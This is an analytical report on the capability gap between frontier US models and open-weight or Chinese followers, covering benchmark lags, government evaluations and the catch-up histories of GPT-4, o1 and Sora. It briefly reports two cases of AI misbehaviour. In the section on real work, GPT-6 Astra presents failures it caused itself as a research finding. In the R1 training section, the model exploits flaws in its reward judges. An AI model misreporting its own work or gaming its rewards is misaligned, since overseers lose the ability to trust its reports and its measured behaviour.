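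Suppose a leader releases its model 114 days after training ends, and a follower releases its model after 30 days. Kimi K3's public lag of 133 days on the ECI would then correspond to 133 + 114 − 30 = 217 days between the ends of training. The 30-day figure is invented, since followers seldom publish when they finished training, but a difference of a few months between the two delays is plausible.

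Cloutier and colleagues argue that these waits don't explain why followers have been catching up faster, because GPT-4's wait was longer than Fable 5's. That is a fair point about the trend, but it rests on only two models and doesn't cover models that a leader never releases. Those models have no ECI score, so the public frontier stays flat while the leader keeps advancing internally. Followers then appear to be catching up even if the real gap is growing. Epoch AI lists unreleased models as one of two reasons its estimate may be too low. The other is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones.

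A lag that stays constant in months can hide a growing difference in what the models can do, because progress has sped up. Before reasoning models, the best ECI score rose by about 6 points a year, compared with 14 since. A follower four months behind was about 2 points behind at the old pace and is almost 5 points behind at the new one. Using a different method, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up by 90% in April 2024.

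### Whether the gap is closing

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed to catch up halves with each new type of model. They divide recent history into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), and use benchmarks from each. In mid-2023, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9 on their combined scale against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open-weight models did not close that gap until July 2024. In the reasoning period, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 caught up with o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agent period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

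They explain the pattern as a cycle in which one laboratory finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. This account is plausible, but the halving is based on three periods and depends on which models are compared. GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 on the researchers' own tests, and an open-weight model first matched it after six months. With that figure, the catch-up time fell by less than a third from the reasoning period. On the ECI, the original R1 passed o1-preview in January 2025, after 4.3 months. That is less than the 4.8 months in the agent period, so the trend disappears.

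Epoch AI's average gap, by contrast, rose from three months to four, but this is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The first average covers almost three years and the second only five months, and Epoch AI revised the index in between.

A better test is to calculate all the lags from one edition of the index. On the September table, the open-weight models that set new records between May 2025 and July 2026 had backward-looking lags of 3.3 to 7.5 months, averaging about five and a half. The five most recent record-setters were Kimi K2.5 (5.7 months), GLM-5.1 (4.6), Kimi K2.6 (5.0), GLM-5.2 (6.9) and Kimi K3 (4.4). These lags show no clear trend, which fits Lambert's view that the gap has been roughly steady. That steadiness surprised him, given how much more the American laboratories spend. He suggests that each further gain in performance may require multiplying compute, so even a large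 advantage in resources gives only a modest lead.

The best evidence for a narrowing gap comes from Moonshot's latest models. Kimi K3 cut the difference between the best open-weight and closed models from 10.5 ECI points to 5.2, and Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index within 64 days. But in October, three months after K3 came out, Epoch AI still found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Two releases by one company are too few to establish a trend, especially while the leaders hold back stronger models. The gap in general capability between public models was probably steady until mid-2026 and may have narrowed since, while the gap between the laboratories' best internal models could have grown.

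## Whether a follower that matches the scores matches the model

In April 2026, DeepSeek released V4 Pro with test results that put it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested it and found it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek chose the tests in its own report, while CAISI used nine benchmarks it had chosen in advance. The questions in two of those nine, PortBench and a "semi-private" edition of ARC-AGI-2, aren't public.

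| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
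| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and nearly tied with it on GPQA. But it trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points and GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 on the first three tests in the table. A ceiling effect explains part of the contrast, since a better model has little room to pull ahead on a test where every model scores 90% or more.

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, the approach behind the ECI, on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and V4 scores 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4's. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time, and 58% of the time on one that V4 solves 10% of the time. Given the margins of error in the two scores, GPT-5.5's odds could be anywhere from about 10 to 16 times V4's.

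### How far to trust CAISI's figure

Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, and CAISI also put together the hacking benchmark. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which administers the export controls on AI chips, so the US government has an interest in a finding that Chinese firms are far behind. CAISI also counts five subjects equally, with only one test each in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. The three tests on which V4 did worst therefore carry roughly half the weight, and a suite with more science and mathematics would have shown a smaller gap.

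Some of CAISI's precautions address these objections. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model correctly. It also gave every model the same token budget on each test, though a fixed budget can lower the score of a model that needs long reasoning traces.

Other testers found similar gaps. Epoch AI, which is not a government body, put V4 8.5 months behind GPT-5 on its index. The UK's AI Security Institute tested V4 in a simulated attack on a company network, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not itself at the frontier in hacking. Clark (2026) reports that result in *Import AI 465*. He co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest of his own, but he quotes the institute directly. Eight months therefore seems a fair estimate of V4's overall lag.

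CAISI had found the same pattern in an earlier Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested in November 2025. The model scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5, but 40.0% on a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and first in an arena where people compare web pages built by different models. No Chinese model had led that arena's ranking before, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, K3 solved less than half as many problems as the best American models.

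A week after the announcement, the British and American institutes published a joint test of K3's hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One part, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. In the other, the model must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network, about 20 hours' work for a human expert.

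| Test | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding arena (rating) | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5), 1,618 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 39% | Close to 90% for the best |
| ExploitBench (overall score) | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench (tasks ending in full control) | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Network attack (average step reached) | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attack (completed attempts) | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

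K3 leads Fable 5 by 48 points in the arena, but under the usual Elo formula this means people prefer K3's page only about 57% of the time. The differences in mathematics and hacking are far larger.

The institutes called their assessment preliminary. They switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores measure what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. The network also had no defenders. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives evidence that the gap may be shrinking on some long hacking tasks. On Irregular's own test, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and K3 did so a few months later.

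People who assessed Kimi K3 in the same month reached very different verdicts. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared the lead gone, citing K3's first place in front-end coding and its position above Claude Opus 4.8 in a general ranking of text answers. Moonshot AI's own *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* said that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), and *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, both concluded that K3 was several months behind.

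| Source | Evidence | K3's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Arena rankings | None |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days |
| scaling01 | Preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| thezvi | Overall judgment | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

The estimated lag gets longer as the evidence broadens from people's preferences to a wide range of difficult tests. K3 had caught up in some skills, but a general lag of four to six months fits the rest of the evidence best.

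### Public and private benchmarks

If firms train towards well-known tests, followers should do worse on tests whose questions they can't see. In spring 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind across nine public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind across eight private ones.

The method sets marks on each benchmark, usually at every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a mark and the first open-weight model passing it. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was the first open-weight model to pass several marks, 4.3 months after o1-preview became the first closed model to pass them. The gap on both kinds of benchmark was smallest around the time of R1 and has grown since.

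The comparison has only about 110 data points since 2023, so few cover any one season. Many benchmarks were never run on all the important models. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which crossings were reliable enough to count, and the researchers overruled some of its rejections.

Several biases could also exaggerate the gap on private benchmarks. OpenAI has had access to problems from FrontierMath, which counts as a private benchmark here. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. The private benchmarks also test different skills from the public ones, since all three reasoning benchmarks are private. Secrecy may therefore explain only part of the difference. CAISI and Epoch AI also found that followers do worse on private tests, so that finding is fairly well supported,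 but the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Why scores can overstate a follower's ability

One cause is contamination, where a benchmark's questions or answers get into the training data, often because someone posted them online. The model can then reproduce a memorized answer without being able to work it out.

Even without leaked test questions, a developer can train towards a public benchmark by creating reinforcement learning tasks that closely resemble those in it, as Cloutier and colleagues point out. The model gets better at such tasks, but the improvement may not carry over to others. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the leading American laboratories pay huge sums for new training tasks, which the sellers later offer to followers at a steep discount. Lambert expects Chinese firms to keep up wherever someone can build tasks that mirror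 a popular benchmark, and to struggle in fields such as law, accounting and health care, where the data is more private.

Lambert thinks the Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones do, but calls it naive to attribute their success to that alone. Leaders can also have high scores that don't lead to use. He notes that few people used Google's Gemini 3 for agents, despite its outstanding scores.

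Distillation can transfer some skills and not others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain K3's poor hacking results, if Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, as the White House alleges. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so those answers would contain little about hacking. This is plausible, but it can't explain K3's equally large deficit in mathematics, which Anthropic doesn't block. A more general weakness in long, difficult reasoning would explain both.

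Effort settings also affect the comparison. Moonshot ran its published tests of K3 at maximum effort, which makes the model write long reasoning traces. According to thezvi, K3 typically used many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests. The scores are genuine, but a customer has to pay for the extra tokens and wait for them.

The comparison also depends on which skills are tested. scaling01 counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and none tested hacking, biology, chemistry or the handling of very long texts.

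Short tests can hide differences that become large in long tasks, because small errors add up. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%. They look almost equal on a one-step test, but on a 50-step task where any error means failure, the first succeeds 61% of the time and the second only 22%. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually weaker, but the results of long tests fit this pattern. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and law, gave Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 18.4% each in January. The two open-weight models it covered scored below 5%.

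### Evidence from real work

Even the leading models' scores are a poor guide to how well they do a job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models some of its regular work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task. In one experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

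In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two with the highest ECI scores. A follower that matches those scores has therefore matched models whose work a person still needs to check and repair.

Time horizons allow a more direct comparison between leaders and followers. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, put Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon at 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model more than eight months older. At an 80% success rate, K2 Thinking's horizon was 15 minutes.

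Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that leading public models have since reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a follower six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's, or roughly 8.5 hours compared with 27. A lag that sounds short can therefore determine whether a model can finish a day's work by itself.

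People's choice of models gives mixed evidence. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found that K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their combined benchmark, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, so their preference doesn't reflect the model's ability alone.

Open-weight models nonetheless have many users. Chinese ones accounted for about 41% of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the gap with the United States. But downloads are free and don't show what people do with a model or whether they keep using it. They also vary widely between models with similar scores. In their first months, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1, though CAISI found Kimi more capable. Huxiu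 relies mainly on users' reports and finds Chinese models close to American ones in short tasks and Chinese conversation. In programming tasks that last for hours, Chinese models more often lose track of information or go wrong, and Huxiu expects that gap to last another one to two years.

### Where followers are equal or better

Followers' models are often cheaper. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on tasks that both could solve. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that Mozilla also found Chinese models much cheaper to use, though four months behind.

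K3 has less of this advantage. Axios put its price 40% below Opus 4.8's, but that discount disappears if K3 needs two-thirds more tokens to do the same work. On one word-puzzle test, K3 cost more to run than Fable 5.

K3 is also among the best models at some valuable kinds of programming. Moonshot gave several models up to 24 hours to speed up the code that runs calculations on AI chips. K3 performed about as well as Fable 5 and much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot designed that test, but scaling01 also places K3 level with Fable 5 on KernelBench, a benchmark of the same skill. Faster code reduces the compute that experiments need, which helps a firm that is short of it. An early version of K3 did most of this optimization work for Moonshot's team late in the model's development.

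Many customers don't need the best model. A programmer who checks every change may find that a model several months behind is good enough, and may value being able to run it privately. The top-ranked model can also be weak in some fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 expert tasks in 11 fields, but did badly in software engineering.

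### What a claim of parity must show

A claim that a follower has matched a leader in general ability, and not just in one skill, should come with:

- results on questions the developer could not have seen, preferably from several testers with different interests;
- separate scores for each major skill, including those the developer left out of its announcement;
- the cost, time and number of tokens behind each score;
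- success rates over repeated attempts at tasks that take a skilled person a day or more;
- a comparison with the leader's best model on the same date, including unreleased models where anyone has tested them;
- evidence that people who have tried both models trust the follower with their hardest work.

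## Three histories of catching up: GPT-4, o1 and video generation

The time rivals take to catch up varies widely around the average. They took about a year to match OpenAI's GPT-4, which required an enormous pretraining run. They took only a few months to match o1, whose reasoning ability came from a much shorter stage of training on top of an existing model. In video generation, several rivals had products on the market before OpenAI began selling its own model, Sora.

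### GPT-4: about a year

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Its technical report listed test scores but left out the model's size, data, hardware and compute. Outsiders commonly estimate the compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training the company's foundation model cost "much more" than $100 million, according to Parameter's *DeepSeek claims AI model training cost just $294,000, far below US rivals*.

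Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 with a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. But Google had generated 32 answers to each question, and with OpenAI's simpler method Ultra scored only 83.7%. Customers couldn't use Ultra until February 8, 2024, 331 days after GPT-4's release. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on March 4, 356 days after GPT-4, and it scored 86.8% with OpenAI's method.

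Open-weight models took longer. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on July 23, 2024, 497 days after GPT-4, with an MMLU score of 87.3%. By the time DeepSeek-V3 appeared on December 26, rivals were trying to match GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May. V3 scored 94.1 on the combined benchmarks of Cloutier and colleagues, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o, so DeepSeek nearly matched it after 227 days.

Of the two open-weight models, V3 took less than a tenth as much compute to train. By the six-times rule, it used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, while Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.8 × 10²⁵. One reason is that V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Better methods also helped. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* notes that Meta's smaller Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and did much worse. Late followers therefore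 need less compute partly because training has become more efficient for everyone, whether or not they have copied anything from the leader.

Even Google needed most of a year to catch up with GPT-4 because OpenAI's head start was longer than it appears from the release date. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, before ChatGPT's success set off the spending race. Most rivals began spending on that scale only after GPT-4 was complete.

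Rivals also had to do a full pretraining run, which takes a large cluster of chips and a lot of time. DeepSeek later trained V3 on 2,048 chips in about 55 days. At the same speed, that cluster would have needed about eleven months to perform the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4. Rivals could buy GPT-4's answers, but these mainly help with the later stages of training. Experience probably mattered more. Google had invented the Transformer, and Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI.

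The year rivals took to match GPT-4 may understate how hard it is to catch up when the frontier is advancing. According to Cloutier and colleagues, frontier capabilities did not rise much beyond GPT-4 during this period, which OpenAI used to make the model cheaper and faster.

### o1: about four months

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that accuracy improved with more training and with longer reasoning. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* describes how OpenAI kept the method secret and showed users only a brief summary of each reasoning trace.

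DeepSeek opened a preview called R1-Lite on November 20, 69 days after the release of o1-preview, and reported that it performed about as well on two mathematics tests. Alibaba released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview about a week later, and Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that showed its reasoning on December 19. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5. Both scored close to the full version of o1 in mathematics.

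Moonshot and DeepSeek released their models on the same day, so neither could have copied the other's finished model. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* describes how both firms used reinforcement learning to improve their models' reasoning, as OpenAI had with o1. Learning from o1 that this worked may have helped them, but DeepSeek already had most of what it needed. It had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in early 2024 and a more efficient way to run attention calculations that June.

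DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 17 version of o1. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing OpenAI's API from mainland China.

| Benchmark | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
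| Aider (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

Epoch AI counted 11 published comparisons between o1 and R1, and o1 won six. It still expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, since developers tend to publish the results that favor them. Epoch AI's own index confirmed this. R1 passed the older o1-preview 130 days after that model's release, but it did not pass o1.

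### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from V3-Base, the pretrained version of V3. It used reinforcement learning alone, without any example answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared each answer with the known solution, or ran the code on test cases, and rewarded the correct ones. It also rewarded answers that marked where the reasoning ended and the final answer began.

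The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question:

**Advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards**

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the words of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. DeepSeek limited the size of each update and penalized the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself. The older standard method also trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO saves memory and compute by leaving out this second model.

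If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore works only if the starting model sometimes answers correctly. This is one reason Epoch AI thinks building a base model as good as V3 was most of the difficulty.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. The model had not learned this entirely from trial and error, because V3's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematical reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. American officials allege that DeepSeek also deliberately trained on rivals' outputs. DeepSeek's researchers said that R1's success did not depend on such outputs, according to Scientific American's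 *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it again:

1. It fine-tuned the model on thousands of R1-Zero's reasoning traces, which people and V3 had rewritten in a more readable style. The AIME score of the resulting model was only 59.0%, well below R1-Zero's.
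2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The score rose to 74.0%.
3. It had this improved model answer many questions and kept about 600,000 correct answers. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, then fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set. This raised the score to 78.1%.
4. It did a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. For general requests, models trained to judge helpfulness and safety supplied the rewards, but only during the last 400 steps, because the model learned to exploit the judges' flaws if training went on longer.

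The last step raised R1's AIME score by less than two points, to 79.8%, but it raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers, from 62% to 88%. DeepSeek also used the examples from step three to teach smaller models to reason.

### What R1 cost

The best-known figure for DeepSeek's costs, $5.6 million, is for V3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) arrives at it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 96% of those hours. The report says the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the cluster. If each chip cost $30,000, the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used would have cost about $61 million.

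The figure is credible as an estimate of the final training run. *What went into training DeepSeek R1* and *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) both calculated that V3 needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which fits the reported hours. Epoch AI even thought the run used more chip time than such a model should need.

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1's reasoning training until September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. The new version lists 147,000 chip hours, worth $294,000 at the same rent:

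- $202,000 to train R1-Zero
- $10,000 to create the fine-tuning examples
- $82,000 to train R1 itself

DeepSeek's $294,000 covers only the steps from V3 to R1, while Altman's $100 million covers a whole foundation model, so Parameter's comparison of the two is misleading. Together, V3 and R1 cost about $5.9 million in chip time.

Even that leaves out the search for a method that worked. DeepSeek first tried its approach on a smaller model and did not disclose the cost. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a fully open model, gives an idea of how much compute such trials take. To choose one setting for supervised fine-tuning, its developers tried four values, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That came to almost 37,000 chip hours, a quarter of R1's reasoning budget, for a much smaller model. If DeepSeek spent more compute on experiments than on final runs, as Epoch AI says MiniMax and Zhipu AI do, its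 total compute cost was more than $11.7 million.

Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1 took ten times as much compute as R1. The estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the later stages of training, so the tenfold difference comes mostly from the two base models. It is not evidence that DeepSeek used less compute than OpenAI to add reasoning.

A second case also suggests that reasoning training can be cheap. The Chinese firm MiniMax spent three weeks and about $530,000 on reinforcement learning for its M1 model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). Like DeepSeek, MiniMax already had a large base model to start from.

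DeepSeek also charged customers far less for R1, at $2.20 per million output tokens compared with OpenAI's $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margin, so it is weak evidence of what either model cost to train.

### Sora and its rivals

OpenAI previewed Sora on February 15, 2024, with clips of up to a minute that looked far better than anything rivals had shown. Its report described the general design, a diffusion transformer, which turns visual noise into video step by step, but gave no model size or training compute. Only selected testers could use Sora until it went on sale on December 9.

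By then, customers had several alternatives. On June 6, the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou opened its model, Kling, to some users in China, 112 days after Sora's preview. The American start-ups Luma and Runway followed within a month. Google had announced its first Veo model in May, but at first gave only a few users access.

Nobody could check whether these models matched Sora, because outsiders couldn't run it and OpenAI had chosen the clips it showed. A later comparison suggests that Sora was no longer clearly ahead when it went on sale. Arena (2026) ranks models by the votes of people who see two videos without knowing which models made them. On December 1, 2026, it ranked the original Sora 48th of 51 models and Google's Veo 2, announced a week after Sora's public release, 42nd.

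Kuaishou, Luma and Runway could not have distilled Sora at scale, because almost nobody outside OpenAI could generate videos with it. Rivals did not need OpenAI's report to learn about the diffusion transformer design, which researchers had published in 2022. The companies that later did best also had plenty of video. Kuaishou and ByteDance run large short-video platforms, and Google owns YouTube. Access to this video probably helped them, though they disclose little about their training data.

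OpenAI retook the lead in September 2025 with Sora 2, which generated sound along with video and launched with a phone app. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to iDrop News' *Sora-ry, Not Sorry*. OpenAI's technical lead was small and brief. By December, Google's Veo 3.1 was slightly ahead of Sora 2 Pro in Arena's ranking, according to SiliconFlow's *Text-to-Video Arena*.

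Chinese models then pulled ahead. By June 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 shared first place in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. Both were 139 points above Sora 2 Pro, which means voters would prefer their videos to Sora 2 Pro's about 69% of the time. Seedance 2.0 had come out in March, about six months after Sora 2 Pro.

OpenAI had already decided to leave the market, and on March 24, 2026, it announced that it would discontinue Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a lot of compute when all the frontier companies were short of it, and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business products. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* dates the app's closure to April 26 and the API's to September 24. An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*) that the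 research team was staying together to work on simulating the physical world for robotics.

Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash now leads Arena's ranking. It reached the top on November 5, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, and Google cut its price by 30% at the same time. On December 1 the model had 1,541 points and Kling 4.0, the best model from another company, had 1,505, so voters would choose Google's video over Kling's about 55% of the time. Sora 2 Pro was 14th with 1,368.

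The ranking depends on the test, as it does for language models. In October, the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE scored MiniMax's H3 at 71.5 for turning still images into video and Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash at 67.4. But 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) notes that SuperCLUE gave some models, including Google's, zero on questions where content filters or length limits prevented a result. H3 is open-weight, and in August it was only seven points behind the leader in Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. Leading video firms have published very little about what their models cost to train.

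### Lags and costs compared

The costs below are for chip time in the final training runs, at $2 per chip-hour. The Llama figure uses the roughly 31 million chip-hours that Meta reported.

| Leader's model | Follower | Lag | Follower's compute (operations) | Follower's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra, by Google's method | 331 days | Not published | Not published |
| GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | 356 days | Not published | Not published |
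| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | 497 days | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $62 million |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | 227 days | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million |
| o1-preview | R1-Lite, in mathematics | 69 days | Not published | Not published |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | 4 × 10²⁴ | $5.9 million |
| Sora (preview) | Kling, quality not compared | 112 days | Not published | Not published |
| Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 | Under 3 months | Not published | Not published |
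| Sora 2 Pro | Seedance 2.0 | About 6 months | Not published | Not published |

These cases are well known because rivals did catch up, so they leave out most of the slow and failed attempts. Meta, for example, matched GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 but fell back in 2025 with Llama 4 Maverick, which Cloutier and colleagues blame for ending the momentum of open-weight models that year. Meta also reportedly considered abandoning Behemoth, a larger version of Llama 4. Firms that give up before releasing anything don't appear in a chronology.

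The table also records the fastest followers, which can catch up much sooner than a typical firm. Suppose each firm needs twelve months on average to match a leader, with the same chance of success every month. If six firms try independently, the first should succeed after about two months. The growing number of capable AI firms could therefore shorten the time until the first rival catches up, even if no single firm has become faster.

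Rivals caught up with o1 faster than with GPT-4, but the two tasks were very different. Matching GPT-4 took a new pretraining run on a scale few firms could manage. To match o1, DeepSeek could start from V3, which it had already pretrained, and the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took about twelve days on 512 chips. The next advance that requires a much larger pretraining run may again take rivals a year to match, especially if they can't get enough chips.

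Leaders have also sped up. Cloutier and colleagues found that the average time between frontier releases fell from 213 days in the GPT-4 period to 120 in the reasoning period and 51 in the agent period. Llama 3.1 405B therefore trailed GPT-4 by about 2.3 release intervals. In the reasoning period, open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up on the same researchers' tests, or about 2.2 intervals. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, or about 2.9 intervals. Each release may now be a smaller improvement, but by this measure followers are no closer than they were in 2024.

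## Public reproductions of frontier results and what they cost

A public reproduction resembles an experiment more than a rival firm's history does. A group with known resources tries to rebuild a result that another developer has fully or partly described, then reports what it did and how close it came. If the group succeeds without inside help, the time it took is an upper bound on how long the developer's secrets could delay a capable rival. A failure is harder to interpret because the group may simply have lacked compute.

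### Rebuilding GPT-3

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model's design, size and test scores, but the company did not release the weights, code or training data. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, less than 2% of the usual estimate for GPT-4. EleutherAI, an online group of volunteers, set out to rebuild GPT-3 with donated computing power. Meta followed with OPT-175B, and BigScience, an international project led by the start-up Hugging Face, built a similar model called BLOOM.

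| Model | Parameters | Operations | Chips | People | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, June 2021 | 6 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | Google chips, donated time | 2 main developers | Level with a small version of GPT-3 |
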